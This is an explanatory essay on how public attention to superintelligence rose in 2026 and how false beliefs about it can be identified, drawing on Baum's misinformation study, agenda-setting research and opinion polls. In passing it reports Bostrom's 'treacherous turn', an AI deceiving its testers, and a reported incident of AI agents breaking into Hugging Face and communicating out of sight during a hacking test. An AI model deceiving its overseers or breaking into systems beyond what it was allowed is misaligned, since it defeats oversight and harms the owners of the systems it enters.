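# Public attention to superintelligence and the correction of false beliefs about it

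## What superintelligence is and what counts as a false belief about it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual respects. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it, how soon, and whether it would be a great benefit or a catastrophe. Mostly specialists argued about this until 2026, when it became front-page news. As the audience grew, false beliefs became more common, and some people now dismiss or fear the whole subject for bad reasons. Psychologists and political scientists know a fair amount about how false beliefs spread and how to correct them, but they learned most of it by studying other subjects, especially global warming.

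Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced than superintelligence. It means AI that can reason and work across a wide range of domains at about human level, unlike a program that only plays chess. People don't always keep the two terms distinct. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is already some way towards superintelligence, and the United States government has lately used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, uses the more usual sense of a mind much more intelligent than any human. The range of a system's abilities matters as much as their level, so one that outdid every mathematician but botched ordinary office work would not qualify as superintelligent.

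### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

People trying to build superintelligence write about it as something that does not exist yet. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they wrote that if building superintelligence meant people losing control over the future, OpenAI would prefer not to build it at all.

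AGI is more disputed. OpenAI said in September that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). This is a company's description of a product it sells, and whether it is accurate depends on how one defines AGI.

AI models change from month to month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index ranks models against one another, and no score on it represents superintelligence. Progress is also uneven. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra,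 had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways.

Several companies say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI's stated mission is AGI that benefits all of humanity. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who speaks of "humanist superintelligence", and Meta renamed its AI research arm to stress the same goal. On 1 December Altman told a conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of anywhere in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The day before, he had called for limits on how smart such systems may become.

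### Attention, belief and salience

Attention means noticing an issue at all. Belief is what a person takes to be true about it. Salience is how much weight a person gives the issue relative to everything else they worry about or vote on. The three often don't go together, though people confuse them. For example, someone can read about superintelligence every week, believe it is science fiction, and vote based on grocery prices.

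In the American midterm elections of November 2026, people held a definite opinion about AI but gave it very little weight. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local contests over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When pollsters asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Yet Brent Buchanan, the head of a Republican polling firm, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at one per cent.

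Both numbers are easy to misread. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, points out that 21 of the restrictive measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only added an approval or zoning step. The votes also had little to do with superintelligence. People complained about electricity bills and water, and some members of Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the facilities. He may well be right, but a vote against a building is almost no evidence of what the voter believes about machines smarter than humans.

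### Baum's account of misinformation

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked how to reduce the spread of false beliefs about superintelligence. He called the paper the "first extended study" of the subject, and he tried to stay out of the argument over who is right about superintelligence itself.

Baum came to the subject from debates over global warming. In *October Newsletter*, he explained that very profitable industries drive the risk in both cases, but researchers had studied the warming debates in great detail and the AI debates barely at all. The paper's main weakness is its reliance on evidence from other fields. Baum ran no experiments, and nearly all the evidence he cites comes from climate, health policy and science classrooms. In 2018, it was an assumption that this evidence also applied to a technology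 nobody has built.

Baum defines misinformation as "false or inaccurate information", a dictionary definition that doesn't consider motive, so a journalist who honestly misreads a study and prints the mistake has spread misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intention to deceive. Baum's model for it is the tobacco industry, which pioneered the practice in the 1950s to avoid regulation. He thought AI companies had the profits and the motive to do the same, though he saw only hints of it at the time.

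Baum sorts the remedies by timing. Prevention keeps a false claim from spreading, for instance by educating the prominent people who comment on superintelligence. Correction is for people who have already encountered the claim, and might involve a detailed explanation of why it is wrong. Baum leans towards prevention because many experiments suggest that false claims are hard to dislodge once people have taken them in. He acknowledges that researchers had studied correction extensively and prevention very little, so the remedies he favours have the least evidence behind them.

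Baum listed the audiences in rough order of importance. Developers come first, because a team with mistaken ideas about how its system might behave under testing could misjudge the danger of building it. The institutions that fund and regulate developers come second, including companies, universities, governments and private donors. Thought leaders are third, a group that includes safety and policy researchers, other AI scientists, public intellectuals and celebrities. The lay public comes last. Baum did not rank the groups formally, because a group's priority depends on the chance of reducing misinformation within it, and he wrote that the public's significance was "not well established".

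By November 2026 voters were affecting the AI industry's building plans. The morning after the midterms, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether they would have to reset their expectations for the next year's data-centre capacity, according to an unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races, while well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

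### Four classes of claim

Before correcting a belief about superintelligence, people have to decide whether it is false. A workable test has three steps. The first is to ask whether evidence could settle the claim. If it could not, the claim is a value judgement. The second is to ask whether the evidence has settled it. If informed experts still disagree, the question is open. If the evidence has gone against the claim, the third step is to ask whether it was accurate when it was first made. If it was, the claim is outdated; if not, it was false from the start.

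In 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. This was plainly false. Baum replied with his own survey, which had identified 45 such projects, many of them in companies, and pointed out that one was under way at Harvard. Pinker also called the concept of AGI "barely coherent". Baum counts that as false too, citing the field's journal and professional society. This argument is weaker, because people have founded journals on confused ideas before. Philosophers can also reasonably disagree about whether a concept is coherent, which they can't do about whether the projects existed.

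Baum's own paper contains an outdated claim, describing OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged funding. That was a fair description in 2018, but the company has since reorganised, and in October 2025 it added a notice to one of its own web pages warning that the information there about its structure was out of date. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, which predates modern systems, now carries a similar warning. Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date even faster. In the talk that Business Standard covered, Altman said that few people at the start of 2026 expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics, though he has an interest in telling the story that way. Still, someone who formed a reasonable belief in January about what AI could not do may well be wrong by December and need newer information.

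The date of superintelligence is an open question. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers (AI systems that do research) might arrive within a year. He then added, "We also might not." In 2018, Baum found that experts disagreed widely about when superintelligence might arrive and whether it was possible at all. A fact-checker therefore should not mark someone wrong for believing that it is close or that it is decades away.

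Altman's post of 30 November, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), contains both a value judgement and a factual claim. He wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", and no measurement could show an answer to that to be false. OpenAI's leaders had already argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, though they admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. The factual claim is that AI systems vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, and researchers can gather evidence for or against it. Most speeches and articles about superintelligence will contain more than one class of claim, so the test has to be applied to each claim separately.

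### Why a forecast is hard to call false

False beliefs about superintelligence are harder to identify than many other kinds of misinformation. Baum contrasts them with the false claims that childhood vaccines cause autism and that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Researchers can compare the very many children who have had the vaccines with those who have not, and the evidence clearly shows that vaccines do not cause autism. They have no cases of superintelligence to compare because nobody has built one. It may also differ greatly from anything that exists, and when Baum wrote, relatively few people had studied it.

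Forecasts about superintelligence are also hard to judge true or false. Nobody can show before the end of 2030 that "someone will build superintelligence by 2030" is false. Building one such machine would refute "nobody ever will", but that claim can never be confirmed, however much time passes. Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to check. If a forecaster gave something a 20 per cent chance and it happened, she was not necessarily wrong, and only a long record would show whether the things she gives a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five. No such record exists for superintelligence. Claims about danger also depend on which system people build, so they could be true of one design and false of another.

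The reason someone gives for a forecast can be plainly false today. For example, someone may expect that AGI will never arrive because they believe nobody is trying to build it. That belief is false, and one can correct it without disputing the forecast.

### The losing side of an open question

Baum uses the word misinformation more widely than this. Some people claim that superintelligence will be built and others claim that it will not. He argues that one of these claims must be wrong and is therefore already misinformation, even though nobody knows which. He treats a dispute about safety testing the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI becomes able to deceive its testers before they realise that it is unsafe. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, expects that people could test the system before it becomes superintelligent and would see its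 faults in time, a possibility called the "sordid stumble". Only one of them can be right about any given system, and the other view is misinformation in Baum's sense.

The logic is fine, but the usage is a bad one to adopt. Teachers and fact-checkers cannot correct a falsehood, and pollsters cannot mark the public's answers right or wrong, without knowing which of two claims is false. Disputants can still use the label against each other. Baum observes that many participants in the debate over whether consciousness matters for superintelligence already maintain that the other side is misinformed. One of the definitions he quotes, information "initially presented as true but later found to be false", does not cover claims that are still unresolved. In practice he concedes much of the point, since he recommends the standard techniques for claims that are already clearly false and more careful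 analysis, including basic research, for those that are not yet resolved.

A drawback of the narrower usage is that some claims that now count as open will turn out to be false, and nobody will have countered them in the meantime. An industry can also try to make a settled question look open, as tobacco companies did with smoking and cancer, so a public dispute is not enough to make a question open. Informed experts must disagree about it, and the evidence must not have settled it. It is also hard to decide who counts as informed. As Baum noted, most AI scientists in 2018 worked on systems with a narrow range of abilities, but people often asked them for their views on AGI.

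## How public attention to superintelligence rises and falls

Most people will never meet anyone who is trying to build superintelligence, so they hear about it mostly from the news and social media. How much they hear changes a lot over time. In September 2026 the subject was very hard to avoid, but a year and a half earlier, people who wanted the public to worry about it were complaining that journalists had lost interest.

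### How a statement becomes a public issue

Public attention to superintelligence usually starts with an event or a statement. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a post on X. He warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, describes him as an unknown researcher posting on X for the first time.

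Journalists then decide whether to report it. They always have more material than room. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw reported that an American newspaper around 1970 used only about 15 per cent of the material available on a given day. Journalists did report Coxon's story. Within days, a senior safety researcher who had been his colleague estimated the chance of AI killing every human within ten years at more than one in ten. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all reported this.

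The news is then repeated, partly because many outlets print the same news agency story. AFP published *Doomsday tech* (2026) three days after the resignation. The story also mentioned that hundreds of scientists and industry figures had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, so an old warning circulated again with the new one. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* attributes the effect of news on public priorities to a very large number of messages about the same issue, rather than to any one of them.

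By then much of the public has noticed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the calls for a slowdown. Politicians respond too. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence that September and that President Trump rejected the idea. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Trump announced on 19 September that he would create an AI force, while Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with the leading AI companies.

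These steps overlap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for slower development, which The Blaze describes as a response to the warnings. Because Amodei heads a leading AI company, the essay was also news, and it gave journalists another reason to keep covering the subject. Attention eventually declines when they run out of such reasons or other news takes over.

### Agenda-setting

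Agenda-setting is the theory that the news influences which issues people consider important, even when it does little to change their opinions about those issues.

McCombs and Shaw tested whether news coverage influences which issues voters consider important in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 voters who had not definitely decided how to vote to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The issues that got the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often, with a correlation of +.967 for major stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

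These figures are less impressive than they look because they compare all the voters together with all the coverage together, across only a handful of main issues, and very high correlations are much easier to get with few data points. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that they had not proved that the coverage caused the voters' priorities. Editors might have been following their readers, though that is less likely here because none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill and five were national. Voters and editors might also have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War.

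Later research makes a better case that news coverage influences public priorities. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counted more than 300 studies, including laboratory experiments and repeated surveys of the same people. The great majority of comparisons between news coverage and public priorities gave correlations of +.50 or higher. In one famous exception that McCombs cites, American news organisations covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but most of the public refused to treat it as relevant to how well he governed.

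McCombs explains such differences by people's "need for orientation". People look to the news for guidance when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel uncertain about it. In one set of results, the correlation between newspaper coverage and people's priorities was +.29 among those with a low need for orientation and +.68 among those with a high need. Superintelligence is a very uncertain subject, so on this theory the effect of coverage should depend mostly on whether people think it is relevant to them. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could ignore a month of headlines about it.

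Coverage can also prompt people to form an opinion where they had none. In five American presidential elections, the more the news covered a candidate, the fewer people placed that candidate at the neutral midpoint of a rating scale. If issues work the same way, a wave of coverage about superintelligence would lead many people to form a first opinion about it, whether well or badly informed.

### The issue-attention cycle

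Agenda-setting explains why public attention follows media coverage, but not why the coverage fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Downs (1972) argued that attention to American domestic problems follows "a systematic cycle of heightening public interest and then increasing boredom with major issues" and mostly does not track how bad the problems are.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists Downs's five stages. First, the problem exists but the public has not taken it up. Then people discover it with alarm and feel enthusiastic about solving it. Next they realise what significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. With superintelligence, the costs would include any benefits that a slowdown delayed, so Downs's model suggests that enthusiasm for slowing down will weaken once people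 start to count them.

Downs based his account on impressions, not measurements. Peters and Hogwood tested it using 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, and the timing varied between areas. They also found that government activity tended to peak during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

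But activity did not fall back to its starting level. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Downs had expected something like this. He thought problems that had been through the cycle would keep getting more attention than those the public had never discovered. One reason is that a wave of alarm leaves behind agencies with staff, budgets and an interest in the subject.

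This is decent evidence for a rise and an incomplete fall, but it concerns government agencies over decades. It cannot show how quickly the public gets bored, and it would miss a burst of attention that lasted six weeks. For superintelligence, it suggests looking at the level attention falls back to as well as the height of the peak. If Trump's AI force becomes a working organisation, for example, it could keep generating news long after most people have stopped searching for the subject.

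### The finite pool of worry

Another explanation for declining attention is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis: people can only worry about so much, so concern about one threat falls when a more pressing one appears. Earlier researchers found that concern about climate change weakened after the 2008 recession.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, since a bigger competing worry is hard to imagine. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of the perceived seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more likely to agree that climate change was real.

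People talked about climate change less during the pandemic, though their view of it hardly moved. Evensen and colleagues also looked at about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent during it. The period also included climate strikes and Australian wildfires, which could have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Other studies have found that worry about climate change does fall during pandemics and armed conflicts, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed.

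Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry, because attitudes become more stable as people get used to a topic. Superintelligence is much newer to most people, so a worry someone acquired in September 2026 may be easier to displace than one they have had for twenty years, though the climate data alone can't establish this.

Critics of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warned about superintelligence, said that talk of it took attention away from AI's existing problems, such as racially biased software in the courts. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi calling it "irresponsibly distracting". Robert Hart, who wrote the essay, replied that the critics offered no evidence for this and that alarm about superintelligence had probably brought money and attention to the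 existing problems as well. His example is a Cambridge research centre that got $13 million largely through the work of a sister centre known for studying the risks of advanced AI. One research grant doesn't tell us much about the public's attention.

### How to measure attention

There are several ways to measure attention, and they often give different answers about the same month.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
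|---|---|---|
| Share of people who followed a story | Whether people say they noticed it | How closely they followed it, and whether they remember correctly |
| News counts | How much outlets published | Whether anyone read it |
| Search volume | How often people looked something up, relative to other searches | Who searched, why, and usually how many of them there were |
| Unprompted mentions | What people name when nobody gives them a list | Concerns they hold but did not think of at that moment |
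| "Most important problem" questions | The issue people rank first | Everything they rank second or lower |

Search volume is the easiest measure of attention to misread. An increase of 5,000 per cent means about 51 times as many searches, but that could be a rise from 100 to 5,100 or from 100,000 to 5.1 million. The reason for a search is also unclear, since a frightened person and someone looking for a joke may type the same words.

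Changes in vocabulary also make it harder to measure attention to superintelligence from searches. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled while interest in the term "AI" was falling. Since the government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, many of those people may only have wanted to know what the president meant.

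"Most important problem" questions have the opposite weakness, because they can show almost no concern about an issue that worries many people. They also partly measure news coverage. Montgomery College's chapter explains that people tend to name whichever news issue comes to mind most easily, which is usually the one the media covered most. The question is therefore a good test of agenda-setting but a poor guide to what people would care about if they thought about it for longer.

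### From Bostrom's book to the lull

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, became a New York Times best seller. Undark credits it with bringing the word into popular consciousness and lending authority to an idea many had regarded as science fiction. The book is dense philosophy, and celebrities helped a great deal in drawing attention to its argument. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to an anthill that engineers would flood without noticing while building a dam. Bill Gates and Elon Musk also gave warnings. It is hard to say how much of the attention came from the argument itself rather than the fame of the people repeating it.

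The next peak came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An open letter that spring called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a shorter statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. AFP recalled in 2026 that the heads of the leading American AI companies had signed the extinction statement. This was unusual because companies rarely warn that their own industry might cause human extinction.

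In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson credits the pause letter with helping to put the risk on the global policy agenda, even though nobody paused. By early 2025, he wrote, existential risk had mostly dropped out of the major media. Wilson was arguing that campaigners should spend more on reaching the public, so he had a reason to emphasise the neglect, and he gives no counts of articles or searches. But he does give useful examples. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, journalists mostly covered it as a corporate drama about leadership. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the American data-centre project Stargate were both large AI stories in early 2025, but neither prompted much coverage of safety.

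This fits Downs's declining stage but not the simplest version of the finite pool of worry, in which an unrelated crisis pushes an issue aside. AI was constantly in the news because journalists were covering its companies, products and share prices, so a count of stories that mentioned AI would have shown no lull.

In 2025 campaigners tried again with a book and a public statement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, argued that a superintelligent AI could form goals that conflict with human interests and that this would threaten humanity's existence. The statement, released in October, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Good figures on the attention either received are hard to find, but neither seems to have produced a reaction close to that of September 2026.

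### The peaks of 2026

The first large burst of attention in 2026 came in February, when Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening" on X. He began by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic. *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026) puts the essay's views at well over 100 million. Stewartson thinks such warnings are industry propaganda, so he had no wish to flatter the essay. But X counts a view when it displays a post on someone's screen, and it can count the same person more than once, so far fewer than 100 million people will have read the long essay to the end.

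In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Industry employees published a letter on 28 July. The break-in stayed in the news as investigators released more details. Antena 3 described the transcripts of rogue agents communicating with one another as the most disturbing episodes of the summer.

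Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that after the September warnings, Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 per cent compared with August. Searches for "what do you need to survive" rose by 1,026 per cent, and searches for water purification tablets and how to make stone tools rose by more than 500 per cent.

The survival searches are much weaker evidence than the question about AI, which is explicitly about the subject and whose timing fits Coxon's resignation. Nibble, which sells a learning app, analysed the survival searches and had an interest in finding that people want to learn practical skills. Hannah Platts, a historian who worked with Nibble, suggested that people might be reacting to an increasingly digital world and not only to fear of AI. Some people may also have searched because they were going camping.

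### Whether the September peak lasted

Journalists were still covering superintelligence in October. On the 23rd Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference in India that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. Even tabloids covered his claim, as in RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). *Google Trends*, an article in the Indian daily Jansatta, reported that Soares had told The Atlantic he had not paid into his retirement fund for ten years because he thought humanity would probably not last another decade. Four days before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

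Public attention to superintelligence was far from deciding votes in the elections of 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed building data centres in their community. But the pollster Brent Buchanan ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, and much of the opposition to data centres had nothing to do with superintelligence.

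In late November and early December, three months after Coxon resigned, Altman's call for limits on how smart AI may become and his remarks about OpenAI's next models were still making news. It is less clear whether the public was still paying as much attention. News coverage shows what journalists thought worth reporting, and the search figures for October are hard to compare with September's because of the government's new vocabulary. Attention may have declined partially, to a level well above that of early 2025. This would fit both the evidence and Peters and Hogwood's findings, but it remains a guess until someone publishes a consistent series that runs through December.

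### Insiders, incidents and arguments

Many people believe that insiders and incidents draw more attention to superintelligence than arguments do. The best evidence is that Coxon's warning drew attention even though it contained little that was new. Researchers had been warning of existential risk for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AI's most eminent scientists, had already put the chance of AI taking over at 10 to 20 per cent, and Soares's estimate was far higher. A book making the argument had been on sale for a year. Coxon was unknown, but he had worked at two of the leading companies and had just given up his job, which made his sincerity harder to doubt.

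The timing of the searches suggests that the insiders' warnings, not the Hugging Face break-in alone, prompted them. The break-in was already public in August, yet searches for "will AI kill us all?" were more than fifty times as high in September. This comparison may understate the effect of the break-in, because the phrase closely matches what the insiders were saying, and someone alarmed by the break-in would more likely have searched for "OpenAI" or "Hugging Face". The break-in may also have made people readier to believe the warnings.

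There are also good counterexamples. Shumer's essay was an argument by someone outside the leading companies and did not depend on any accident, yet it may have been one of the most widely displayed pieces of writing about AI ever. Bostrom's book, also an argument, first made superintelligence a subject of popular debate. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was a very dramatic insider event, but by Wilson's account it drew people's attention to the company and away from the risk.

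A history of public attention would also miss any researchers who resigned with similar warnings and went unnoticed. The September peak is a poor test of the claim because a resignation, a colleague's estimate, a chief executive's essay and a proposed ban all came within a few weeks of one another, soon after a serious incident. Nobody can say how much attention Coxon's post would have drawn in a quiet month. The claim is probably true of September 2026, but it is unproven as a general rule.

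### The reach of books, films and online video

There are few reliable figures for how many people these works reach, and the ones that exist are easy to overrate. A best-seller list shows that a book outsold most others for a while, but not how many copies it sold, and many people buy books about difficult subjects without finishing them. Bostrom's book probably influenced people mostly through journalists and celebrities who passed on simplified versions of it. View counts for online videos, like those for posts on X, can include views that last only a few seconds.

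Films almost certainly reach more people than either book did. RadarOnline's report on Turner ended by listing *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and several others, and Antena 3's account says that people already fear AI because of science fiction. But none of the peaks from 2014 to 2026 described here began with a film. Films seem to give people images of AI long before they hear a warning. This makes their effect on attention very hard to measure, because someone may have seen *The Terminator* thirty years ago, while a search spike can follow a resignation within days.

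Costs are even harder to find. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to read a short text about AI risk and answer two questions. That is about $1.57 a person for roughly three minutes of attention. This figure doesn't show what it costs to reach the public, because Wilson's readers were paid. A publisher or film-maker has to persuade people to give their time without being paid, and often to spend money as well.

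## What opinion polls show, and what they cannot show

News counts and search figures suggest that a great many people noticed superintelligence in 2026, but they can't show what those people believed about it. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI that autumn, and most respondents were worried and wanted companies to slow down. Those two findings are solid, but many of the more exact figures aren't, because they depend heavily on the wording of the question. Polls about whether AI might wipe out humanity have produced figures ranging from 4 to 73 per cent.

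### The polls of autumn 2026

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September, about a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the common preference was to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows down too.

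YouGov ran another poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Reuters/Ipsos poll mentioned earlier measured attention, not whether people agreed with the calls for a slowdown.

The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In that poll, 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore have been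 thinking of terrorists or armies using AI rather than an uncontrollable superintelligence.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

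Different pollsters keep finding that most respondents think AI is developing too quickly, which makes this one of the most reliable results in the field. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and a similar question three weeks earlier had produced a figure of 71 per cent. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47 per cent chose slowing down and another 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

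Most of these questions were about AI in general, or about "future AI systems", and people may have been thinking of chatbots, job losses or killer robots when they answered. All the respondents, in these polls and in every other AI poll discussed below, were Americans, so the results don't show what people in other countries think.

### Whether concern had been rising

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the first of these polls, and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out between the two. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52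 per cent, including in June 2026. So neither the lull in attention in early 2025 nor the viral essay of February 2026 noticeably changed how concerned people were.

Pew conducted its June poll before the September warnings, so it cannot show their effect, and other polls give mixed evidence. YouGov described concerns as rising quickly, but Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March. Both may be right, since people can come to see AI as more dangerous for the world without expecting more harm in their own lives.

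The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and put the same questions to 1,320 adults in June and July. 1,241 people took part both times. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

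Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent within four months. Sampling error can't plausibly explain an increase that large. Over the same period, opinion about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. This is another reason not to treat opposition to data centres as a measure of fear of AI.

### Prompted and ranked concern

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent said they were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. In April of that year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 4 per cent of the population would pick AI, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war and 8 per cent for a pandemic.

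Nearly half the public was concerned about AI ending the human race in YouGov's poll, but almost nobody in Rethink Priorities' poll thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. These results are compatible because the polls measured different things. YouGov measured prompted concern, which is what people report when a pollster asks about a named threat. People can say they are "somewhat concerned" about every threat they are asked about. Rethink Priorities measured ranked concern, where choosing AI meant not choosing nuclear war. Someone who is very worried about AI may still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

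The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could use it to report how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A person who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned. When Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood, 9 per cent of respondents thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. In answer to another question, 72 per cent said they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

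The 4 per cent figure is a useful historical baseline, but no later poll is exactly comparable. The closest may be an August 2025 poll in which YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Sixteen per cent included AI and 55 per cent included nuclear war. People were much more likely to include AI when they could choose three causes instead of one, so the two polls do not show that the share quadrupled.

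Wording also causes differences between polls. YouGov found in March 2026 that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent came half a year later, after the September warnings, so part of the increase could be real. But Quinnipiac named AI and asked only whether it could potentially threaten human survival, which is a much weaker claim. Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the events and how much from the wording.

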